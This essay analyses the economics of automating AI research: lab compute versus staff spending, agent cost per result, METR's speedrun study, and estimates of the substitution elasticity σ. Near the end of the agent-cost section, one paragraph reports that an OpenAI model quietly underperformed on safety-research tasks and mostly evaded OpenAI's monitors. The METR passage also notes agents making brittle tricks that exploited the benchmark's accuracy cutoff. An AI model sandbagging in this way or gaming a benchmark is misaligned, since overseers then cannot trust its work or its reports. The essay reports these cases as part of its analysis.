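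Final training runs take a minority of research compute spending at the Chinese companies, as they did at OpenAI. Denain and Wu put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax's share may be higher because it could learn from companies ahead of it and so needed fewer experiments, but Z.ai was also behind the leaders and its share was close to OpenAI's. Leaving out the final runs reduces compute's share in the last row only to about 70% at both companies, so compute would still be the larger cost of research.

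Anthropic's prospectus allows a rough estimate of compute's share of the company's combined spending on researchers and research compute in 2026. If all compute that didn't serve customers went to research, research compute cost about $6 billion in the first half of the year. If half of the 5,300 employees were researchers costing $1 million a year each, they would have cost $1.3 billion in those six months, and compute's share would be 82%. If all 5,300 were researchers at $1.5 million each, it would still be 60%.

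### Is talent still expensive and compute still cheap?

A researcher costs as much as dozens of chips, and over the past ten or twenty years compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. But the labs whose spending figures are public still spend more on research compute than on all their staff.

It was also less true in early 2026 than a few months before. The price of renting an H100 had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, so $1 million rented 49 of them for a year instead of 67. A researcher whose pay stayed the same had become 27% cheaper relative to chips, which should have made automation slightly less attractive. Yet OpenAI greatly increased the share of its research compute that went to coding agents in 2026, probably because the agents had improved.

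The price that matters to a lab is the price of an agent's work, which may have fallen while chip rents rose. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power now runs more agents.

### Compute's share of spending as a sign of automation

If agents take over researchers' work, a lab should spend more on compute and less on people. Chan and colleagues therefore propose tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, which for a lab is mostly compute, as one indicator of automation. Labs already keep the accounts needed to calculate this share, auditors could check it, and disclosing it would reveal few secrets.

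But many other things change the share. The table starts from a lab that spends 75% of its research budget on compute, and assumes σ is 0.5 where prices change.

| What happens | Compute's share afterwards | Has the lab automated more? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rents rise by 38% | 78% | No |
| Researchers' pay doubles | 68% | No |
| The lab rents a third more chips for a larger training run | 80% | No |
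| The lab rents a third more chips to run agents | 80% | Yes |
| The lab moves a fifth of its chips from experiments to agents | 75% | Yes |

The last row is the most worrying for the indicator because it describes a lab that can't get more chips. Its researchers hand work to agents, and the agents use chips that would have run experiments, so total spending on researchers and on compute stays the same. Automation therefore wouldn't appear in the accounts under the conditions labs faced in 2026. Rising pay could even hide automation, if a lab paid more to keep the few people whose work agents couldn't do.

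Accounting choices affect the reported cost of compute too. A lab that buys chips spreads their cost over several years, while one that rents them records each year's rent in that year. Anthropic has mostly rented so far, but Tully reports that it now plans to buy some chips. Labs also have to decide how much of their shared compute to count as research.

Breaking down research compute by use would solve part of the problem, since the last three rows of the table would then look different. Epoch AI has found one such figure, for OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which has recently been doubling about every month. The figure values the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so a price cut would lower it even if researchers used the agents just as much. A count of chip-hours would avoid this, and would be more useful next to the number of researchers and their average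 pay.

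## Is an AI agent cheaper than a researcher for the same work?

An hour of an agent's work costs much less than an hour of a researcher's. The Rundown AI's newsletter article *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), citing figures OpenAI published in November, reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so an agent-hour cost roughly $50. That estimate is probably low because it divides a median by an average, and heavy users raise the average more than the median. A researcher who costs $1 million a year costs about $500 an hour.

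But without help, the agents completed only 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. To decide who should do a job, a lab needs to know what a finished result costs:

cost per result = (T · p + E + H) / q

T is the number of tokens the agent uses per attempt, and p is the price per token. E is the cost of experimental compute, H is the cost of the human time spent instructing the agent and checking its work, and q is the share of attempts that succeed. If q is 50%, the lab pays for two attempts, on average, to get one result.

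Suppose a researcher needs three hours to test a small change to a training program. An agent working for the same three hours uses $150 of tokens. It runs its experiments on eight H100 chips, which cost about $60 to rent at the March 2026 price of $2.35 per chip per hour. The researcher spends half an hour instructing the agent and checking its work, which costs $250. One attempt therefore costs $460, and at a success rate of 46%, each success costs an average of $1,000. The researcher could have done the job alone for $1,560, including the same experiments.

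The table adds two variations. The success rates come from OpenAI, including 35% for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but the chips and checking times are assumptions.

| | Three-hour task | Six-hour task | Three-hour task with a larger experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used | 8 | 8 | 128 |
| Tokens | $150 | $300 | $150 |
| Experimental compute | $60 | $110 | $900 |
| Human checking | $250 | $500 | $250 |
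| Success rate | 46% | 35% | 46% |
| Cost per result, agent | $1,000 | $2,600 | $2,830 |
| Cost per result, researcher | $1,560 | $3,110 | $2,400 |

Checking is the largest expense in the first two cases, and experimental compute is the largest in the third. Free tokens would lower the agent's cost on the first task only to about $670, while doubling its success rate would halve the cost to $500. The agent costs more than the researcher in the third case because each failed attempt wastes an expensive experiment, while the researcher is assumed to run the experiment only once.

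The comparison also depends on pay. If researchers cost $150 an hour instead of $500, a researcher could do the first task for $510, while the agent's result would cost $620. The break-even point is about $210 an hour, or a little over $400,000 a year. The same agent can therefore save money at a leading lab but be more expensive than a researcher at an employer that pays ordinary salaries, which is the effect on adoption that the theory of induced innovation predicts.

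Dividing by the success rate assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the agent failed because the task is beyond it, retrying won't help, and the lab should give the task to a researcher. The first task then costs about $1,300 on average, because the lab always pays for one attempt and also pays a researcher 54% of the time. Delegation still saves money, but less than half as much as dividing by the success rate suggests.

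An average success rate also hides large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference. If each attempt cost $460, a successful check would cost about $580 and a successful coding task $1,840. A lab that can tell in advance which tasks agents are likely to complete will save much more than one that delegates everything.

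Half an hour of checking may also be too little. In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Mistakes can also survive a first check. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI.

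### Why cheaper tokens may not mean cheaper tasks

The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, the $150 of tokens in the first example would cost about $12 a year later.

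A lab rarely holds performance fixed, though. When tokens get cheaper, it can let agents reason for longer, try several solutions at once or start other agents to help them. If the price of a token halves and the agent uses three times as many, the token cost of each attempt rises by 50%. But if the extra tokens raised the success rate on the three-hour task from 46% to 60%, the cost per result would still fall from $1,000 to about $890.

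The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). The median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, then rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Some of this growth comes from researchers delegating more tasks, so it doesn't show that the average task became more expensive.

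Agents also take on longer tasks as they improve. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if the best agents can do tasks three times as long each year, and the cost of running them on those tasks also triples, they stay equally competitive with people. If the cost grows faster, the newest agents become less competitive even though they can do more.

A simple model shows why long tasks are a problem. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, assumes that an agent has a half-life, a length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and that its chance of success halves again each time the task gets longer by the same amount. With a half-life of h hours, a task of t hours costs c · t · 2^(t/h) per success, where c is the agent's hourly cost. A person who costs w an hour does it for w · t. The two are equal when

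t = h · log₂(w / c)

If a researcher costs $500 an hour and an agent costs $50, the agent is cheaper on tasks of up to 3.3 half-lives. Halving the agent's hourly cost raises that limit by only one half-life, to 4.3, while doubling the half-life doubles the limit. Stakenborg concludes that reliability matters far more than price.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the limit is less sharp than this. If agents succeed at 46% of tasks that take about three hours, a constant half-life implies a success rate of about 21% on six-hour tasks, but agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. However, researchers choose what to delegate, and they may give agents only the long tasks that agents are suited to.

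### The same budget for agents and people

Success rates don't count partial progress or show what happens when a lab keeps spending on the same problem. In a July study, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared how far agents and people get on equal budgets. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the two make the same progress. Agents achieve more than people below that budget and less above it.

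METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants all use eight H100 chips and have to reach the same accuracy in predicting text, but they can change the model's design and almost everything about how it learns. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR first estimated what this progress costs in human labour. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that improved the training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record from its code and related discussion. After METR corrected for the model's underestimates, the result was about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

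METR then gave six AI models a record-setting program from March 2026, which trained in about 86 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and chips over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no speedup, since their apparent gains vanished when METR retimed the programs. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster.

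The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, so METR recalculated them with a lower and a higher figure. Dividing each horizon by the human cost of a 1% speedup gives the speedup the agent had achieved at that horizon.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | Speedup at that point | GPT-5.5's horizon | Speedup at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.1% | $160 | 0.2% |
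| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

The agents almost stop improving once spending reaches the low thousands of dollars. Between the second row and the third, the budgets more than quadruple but the speedups barely change. METR's $150 an hour is the pay of a junior researcher. At $500 an hour, 16 hours of work would cost $8,000, and the horizons would be close to those in the last row. Higher researcher pay therefore justifies running an agent for much longer, but the longer run adds very little speedup.

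These results are preliminary. METR ran each model only once, so a second attempt might have produced a noticeably different curve, and its error estimates cover only the noise in timing the programs. The agents had constant access to 32 chips and probably ran too many experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better setup to reduce the cost without raising the maximum speedup much. The human estimate leaves out compute, but the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on all their records, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

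The contest's maintainer would also have accepted only changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes were brittle tricks that worked only because the program stops at one exact level of accuracy. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they were less useful for other models than people's contributions. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the dollar amounts are probably out of date.

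### Apples within reach

An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget won't necessarily beat a person on a $10,000 budget if a lab runs it ten times. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. The agent is like a robot that picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach all of them. A second robot of the same height has nothing left to pick, because the first has already cleared the lower branches.

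In the model, a share λ of the apples is within the agent's reach. The lab spends x_A on agents and x_H on people, who find the remaining apples they can reach at rates r_A and r_H. Then:

apples remaining = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term is the low apples, which both pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people pick. If agents are the better buy at the start, the lab should spend only on them until the next dollar would find as many apples if it went to people. This happens when spending on agents reaches

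(1 / r_A) · ln[ λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) · r_H) ]

After that, the lab should spend only on people until a better agent comes out.

To illustrate the effect of prices, suppose agents can find only 20% of the possible improvements. At first, researchers find about 1% of all remaining improvements for each $1,000 spent on their time, and agents find about 10% of the remaining improvements within their reach for each $1,000 spent on their work. The table shows the best plan for a lab with a large budget.

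| | Spending on agents before switching to people | Share of all improvements that agents find first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $8,100 | 11% |
| Researchers cost twice as much | $15,600 | 16% |
| Agents cost half as much | $7,800 | 16% |
| Agents can reach 40% of improvements | $17,900 | 33% |

Only the ratio of researchers' pay to the agents' price matters, so doubling the pay has the same effect on what agents find as halving the price. But the better agent in the last row finds twice as much as the original agent would after either change. With the original agent, no change in prices could raise the share above 20%.

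The speedrun fits this pattern fairly well. Its most famous human contribution is Muon, a new method for adjusting a model as it learns, which cut training time by 21% and has since been used to train much larger models. Two AI contributions from before METR's study, a faster library call and a merged pair of chip operations, saved about 1% each. Agents have done better on less optimized programs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days, and roughly 20 of them together made it about 11% faster.

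The model leaves out the help that agents give people, which may be worth more than what agents achieve alone. It also assumes that human discoveries don't create new, easy improvements for agents to find, although a new training method usually has settings that an agent can tune. And labs release new agents so often that each may still be finding improvements when the next arrives, in which case progress would look smooth.

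*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) uses the same flattening to warn that agents' share of a lab's budget understates what they contribute. Agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than a person or to fail however much is spent, so a lab gets a lot from its first spending on them and soon has little reason to spend more. If a lab spends E to get research worth V and stops when another dollar would bring in only a dollar, then E/V equals the elasticity of value with respect to spending, which is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. Suppose this elasticity is 0.25 for agents and 0.8 for people. A lab that spends $100 million on agents and $400 million on people then gets research worth $400 million from the agents and $500 million from the people, so agents account for 20% of the spending but 44% of the value.

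### What labs spend on agents and what they say they gain

OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. The share therefore doubled about every 27 days, close to the monthly doubling that Epoch AI found in the value of researchers' agent use. The share can't grow this fast for long, since a share of 1% that doubled every month would take up all of a lab's research compute in less than seven months.

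Such rapid growth suggests that OpenAI finds agents a better use of chips than some of the experiments they displace. But it is weaker evidence than a purchase would be, because researchers don't pay for the tokens themselves. Someone who spends $23,000 a day on agents, the highest figure Udinmwen reports, is spending almost six times what a researcher paid $1 million a year earns in a working day, and might spend much less if the money came out of a personal budget.

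Whether the spending pays off depends on how much faster agents make research. A researcher who costs $4,000 per workday and uses $2,400 of agents has to become at least 1.6 times as productive to cover the cost at list prices. OpenAI asked 101 people how many of their colleagues they would give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the remaining 60% would have to be about 1.7 times as productive to make up the difference. By the staff's own estimate, then, the agents were worth slightly more than they cost. (The true cost to OpenAI is below the list price unless the chips could have served paying customers instead.)

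People in METR's own survey put their speedup at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives about 4 times. With $2,400 a day of agents, a speedup of 1.4 would make research 14% more expensive, while a speedup of 4 would make it 60% cheaper. But these reports came out before researchers spent that much. At the $600 a day that the median OpenAI researcher was using in August, a speedup of 1.15 would have been enough to break even.

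METR notes that both reports urge a lot of caution, for good reason. People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. Today's agents are far better, but that doesn't make people better at estimating. Respondents may also be thinking only of the tasks they give to agents. If agents make coding four times as fast and coding takes up half of a project, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. Agents also often do jobs that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, and those jobs are worth less than the hours they would have taken.

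Output figures don't rely on self-reports, but they have other problems. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies individual speedups of more than 2 times, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the study had no control group. Even so, the measured 1.9 suggests that Anthropic's self-reported 4 is too high as an estimate of how much the whole research process has sped up.

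These calculations assume that a lab can recognize bad work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. If each attempt costs the same, a completed safety item costs about 1.6 times as much as a completed capabilities item. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem, so a lab that wanted to catch it would also have to pay researchers to check more closely. Checking was already the largest expense in two of the three examples above.

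## Can compute replace researchers, or does each need the other?

A lab with expensive researchers can use compute in place of their time in two ways. It can test more ideas instead of paying someone to work out beforehand which ones are promising, but that saves money only if experiments can replace thinking, whether by humans or AI. It can also have AI agents judge which ideas are promising. This saves money only if AI labour can replace human labour.

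Discussions of σ in AI research often conflate whether agents can replace researchers with whether thought can replace experiments, but the answers can differ. Agents might be able to do everything a researcher does and still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Or careful thought might make most experiments unnecessary, but only people might be capable of it.

### Estimating σ from what labs bought

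Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI labs. They assume that AI systems did no research before 2025, so their σ describes how well experiments replace the thinking of people. Research effort, F, depends on experimental compute, K, and the number of researchers, L:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute in research. In a lab that minimizes its costs, what one more researcher adds, divided by what one more unit of compute adds, equals the ratio of their prices:

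((1 − γ)/γ) · (K/L)^(1/σ) = w/r

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the equation that Whitfill and Wu estimate:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + σ · ln(γ/(1 − γ))

The last term is a constant, so if we plot the log of each lab's compute per researcher against the log of the relative price of researchers, the slope of the line is σ.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, although the periods listed in the paper add up to only 25. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business data company, and include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu took pay figures from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where they could, and filled the gaps from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. For the price of compute, they matched each lab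 with the chips it was probably renting in each year.

Labs don't publish how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu inferred it from published estimates of the compute that went into each lab's models. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every lab in every year.

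With these figures, σ comes out at 2.58, so experiments and researchers are strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a model a thousand times larger. In this version, the input isn't compute but the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. That number is experimental compute divided by training compute, T, times a constant that allows for learning from smaller runs. The equation becomes:

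ln(K/L) = a constant + σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln(T)

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra near-frontier experiments.

The table shows what different values of σ imply if researchers become ten times as expensive relative to compute. If compute keeps getting 24% cheaper each year and pay stays the same, that tenfold change takes a little over eight years. The lab in the table starts with 50 chips per researcher and spends half its budget on each input.

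| σ | Compute per researcher | Equivalent in the original chips | Researchers' cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 380 times as much | 19,000 | 3% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 500 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 158 | 76% |
| 0 | unchanged | 50 | 91% |

At σ = 2.58, researchers almost vanish from the budget, while at σ = 0.5 they take up more of it than before.

### Why the two estimates disagree

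Suppose that over some years the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth of what it was, the lab's largest training run grows a hundredfold, and researchers' pay doesn't change. An experiment at a tenth of the size of the largest run now costs ten times as much as it did, even though each unit of compute is cheaper. Suppose also that compute's share of the lab's research spending rises.

Economists can draw opposite conclusions from the same lab's spending, depending on how they measure the input. If they measure it in units of compute, they will conclude that the lab shifted its budget toward an input that had become cheaper, as it would if experiments could replace researchers. If they count near-frontier experiments instead, they will conclude that the input became more expensive and took up more of the budget, as it would if the lab couldn't do without those experiments.

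The dispute is largely about how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If a researcher can test a new training method on a model that costs $1,000 and trust the result, the growth of frontier models doesn't make research more expensive. But if the researcher has to test it on a model a tenth the size of the largest, research gets more expensive with every generation.

### The fixed ratio, and other weaknesses

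The weakest part of the study is its assumption that experimental compute is always a third of training compute. Epoch AI traces the figures behind it to documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. These listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. How OpenAI separated the two is not public. By Denain and Wu's figures, if only the final runs count as training, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on training, rather than a third as much.

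If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the error would not distort the estimate, because the constant in the equation absorbs it. Each lab has its own constant, so differences between labs would not distort the estimate either. A change in the ratio over time would be a problem, and the ratio can change quickly. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously scaled up training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation. Epoch AI points out that this left OpenAI with more compute relative to the size of its training runs.

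The estimate of σ, 2.58, could stay above 1 even if the ratio of experimental to training compute changed moderately. If the ratio actually fell tenfold while researchers became ten times as expensive relative to compute, compute per researcher would have risen 38-fold instead of 380-fold, and σ would be 1.58. The ratio would have had to fall 38-fold to bring σ down to 1.

The estimate of −0.10 is much more fragile. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if experimental compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. They are then trying to measure how labs substitute between researchers and an input that is constant in the data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, directly on the right and through K, which is a third of it, on the left. Once the regression accounts for training compute, only headcount is left to explain.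 The result therefore shows that labs with similar training compute had similar numbers of staff whatever the relative price of researchers. It doesn't show that researchers are useless without more experiments. Having training compute on both sides is also part of the reason the equation accounts for 98% of the variation.

The estimate of 2.58 has a different problem. It attributes all the growth in compute per researcher to prices, but labs also bought more compute in these years because they had discovered that larger models worked better, and investors gave them the money to build them. They would have bought much of it even if the price had stayed the same. If prices explain only half of that growth, measured in logarithms, σ is about 1.3.

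Whitfill and Wu tried to isolate the effect of prices by using only the part of the relative price that local wages for skilled workers could predict. The results were similar, 2.77 and 0.13. But this method works only if local wages affect a lab's choices solely through what it pays its researchers. A technology boom in San Francisco can raise both local wages and the money available for compute.

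They also repeated the analysis with different data:

| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The 0.89 estimate is qualitatively different from the others, though Whitfill and Wu describe them all as similar. It is below 1, which implies that raw compute and researchers are complements, but its margin of error includes 1. The estimate for the period since 2020, which is most like the present, is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could also be below 1. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

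### The case for complements

Without a reliable estimate of σ from the labs, Epoch AI's researchers have used estimates from other industries. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research needs both thinking and experimental data. They cite Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's 2014 estimate that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If σ is similar in AI research, a growing population of artificial researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run short of experiments.

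Erdil and Barnett also point out that, of the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest improvement in algorithms, each by a factor of three to four a year. This fits the view that experiments drive progress, but it doesn't rule out that thinking could replace them, because labs with fast-growing compute would use it whether σ was 0.7 or 2.

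The same applies to reports that labs are short of compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes labs as constrained by the computing power to run experiments rather than by researchers. A shortage of chips makes an extra chip valuable at any σ. The elasticity determines how well a lab can make up for the shortage by thinking harder about which experiments to run.

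Evidence from factories may also be a poor guide to AI labs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions that elasticities for a whole economy combine too many kinds of capital to predict how AI will substitute for labour in a particular firm or sector. Manufacturing is narrower than a whole economy, but its capital is still mostly machines and buildings. Erdil and Barnett concede that the evidence is poor and that σ in AI research could be 1 or more, though they think this is unlikely.

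### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson answers the argument from manufacturing in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts by working out what a low σ would mean. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, research can't exceed a certain speed even with unlimited thinking. In the model that both sides use, the maximum is:

maximum speed, as a multiple of today's = s^(−σ/(1−σ))

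where s is compute's share of research costs today. Davidson assumes that s is 50%. The last column of the table uses 70% instead, which is closer to the published accounts of AI labs.

| σ | Maximum speed if compute's share is 50% | If it is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times | about 6 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times | about 35 times |
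| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible. An unlimited number of brilliant researchers could improve every part of the software, design much better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the unpromising ones early. He concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. He bases this on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. The result also depends on compute's share. If that share is 70%, a σ of 0.83 gives a maximum of only about 6, so someone who shares Davidson's intuition about speed should put σ above about 0.9.

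His other arguments are about why manufacturing is a poor guide. Most estimates measure what happens within a year or so of a change in labour, but over longer periods firms reorganize production and σ comes out closer to 1. (Ahmad's model of induced innovation makes a similar distinction between switching methods and inventing new ones.) Artificial researchers might reorganize a lab in days or weeks. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated research could multiply the amount of thinking by thousands. Finally, the estimates measure the effect of more workers rather than better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best, and the median answer was six times.

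Forethought's most interesting argument is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the lab can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. One objection is that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that a lab with a fixed stock of chips can't run more of those. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithms should have improved more slowly.

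This is a good reason to doubt a σ of zero for near-frontier experiments, but a weaker reason to expect fast progress on a fixed stock of chips, because labs could also run far more small and medium-sized experiments each year during that decade. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* raises the possibility that better software elsewhere does not much reduce the computation experiments need. In that case, a fixed stock of chips would limit research sooner than Davidson expects.

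There may also be no single σ for AI research. Davidson suggests that some ways of improving AI, such as writing better software around an existing model, need few large experiments, and that labs will concentrate on the methods that make the best use of abundant thinking. A change to a model's basic design may still need a large test run. If Davidson is right, σ for a lab as a whole depends partly on which problems its researchers choose.

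### How a lab could measure it

A lab could learn more from an experiment on itself than from outsiders' estimates of its past spending. In 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each improved the software. If those with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, researchers could easily replace experiments with thought. Ho and Whitfill also want to test how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would help to decide between the two estimates of σ. But this second test needs enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few organizations could do it.

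Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the number of people on each team as well. For labs that find this too expensive, they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

However, doubling an input is unlikely to reveal much about σ. The table shows how much research effort rises when a team that starts with equal spending on researchers and compute adds only researchers.

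| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.33 times | 1.41 times | 1.46 times |
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as many | 2 times | 10 times | 30 times |

When the number of researchers doubles, the difference between strong complements and strong substitutes is only about 10%. No manager could guess that accurately, and random differences between teams would hide it in an experiment unless the lab included a great many teams. The difference is easy to see with ten times the researchers, but no lab can give dozens of teams ten times their staff. A lab could give them ten times as many agents, so AI labour is the most practical choice. The result would then depend both on how well agents do the researchers' work and on how well thinking replaces experiments, so the lab would have to use tasks that agents can already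 do reliably.

A lab can vary compute without hiring anyone, for example by cutting some teams to a tenth of their usual chips for a month. The lab would lose the research those teams would otherwise have done, and a month may be too short for them to learn to work with fewer chips.

### AI labour and human labour

The discussion so far concerns experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead covers substitution between artificial and human researchers. Its model leaves out experiments, and compute means only the inference compute that runs agents.

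On the tasks that AI can do, an agent replaces a person completely, and the only difference is how much compute it takes. But these tasks and the human-only ones are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61 and a plausible range from 0 to 0.83. So agents can fully replace researchers at writing code, while researchers are still needed to decide what code to write.

The figure of 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, rather than from AI labs. The paper also cites Whitfill and Wu's results to support its range, although their σ describes substitution between experiments and people rather than between the tasks within research. Nobody has yet measured how well AI labour replaces human labour across a whole research project.

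Even where agents can do every task, adding more of them may not speed up research proportionally. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, argues that progress could be limited by our ability to divide work among millions of artificial researchers and combine the results. Ten thousand agents can test ten thousand settings at once, but most of them have nothing to do in a project where each step depends on the last.

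For a lab deciding whether to automate, high pay matters mainly through this second kind of substitution, because it makes an agent worth using on any task where the agent is cheaper than a person. Once the lab has agents, the benefit of their extra thinking depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

### Why pay can rise while labs automate

One might expect researchers' pay to fall as agents take over their work. But if the remaining tasks hold up everything else, the people who do them become more valuable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for research output when AI can do a share α of the tasks:

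R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

X is the amount of AI labour, measured as the number of human researchers it is equivalent to on the tasks it can do. The formula holds as long as AI labour is plentiful enough that people do only the tasks AI can't. What one more researcher adds to output is then:

((1 − α) · R / L)^(1/σ)

In this example, the lab with 100 researchers gets agents equivalent to 1,000 more, and σ is 0.61. The table shows what happens as the agents become able to do more of the tasks. The first row shows the lab without any automation.

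| Share of tasks AI can do | Research output | Value of one more researcher | Researchers' share of the value of all labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 2.2 times | 95% |
| 50% | 4.3 times | 3.5 times | 81% |
| 70% | 7.9 times | 4.1 times | 52% |
| 90% | 11 times | 1.2 times | 11% |

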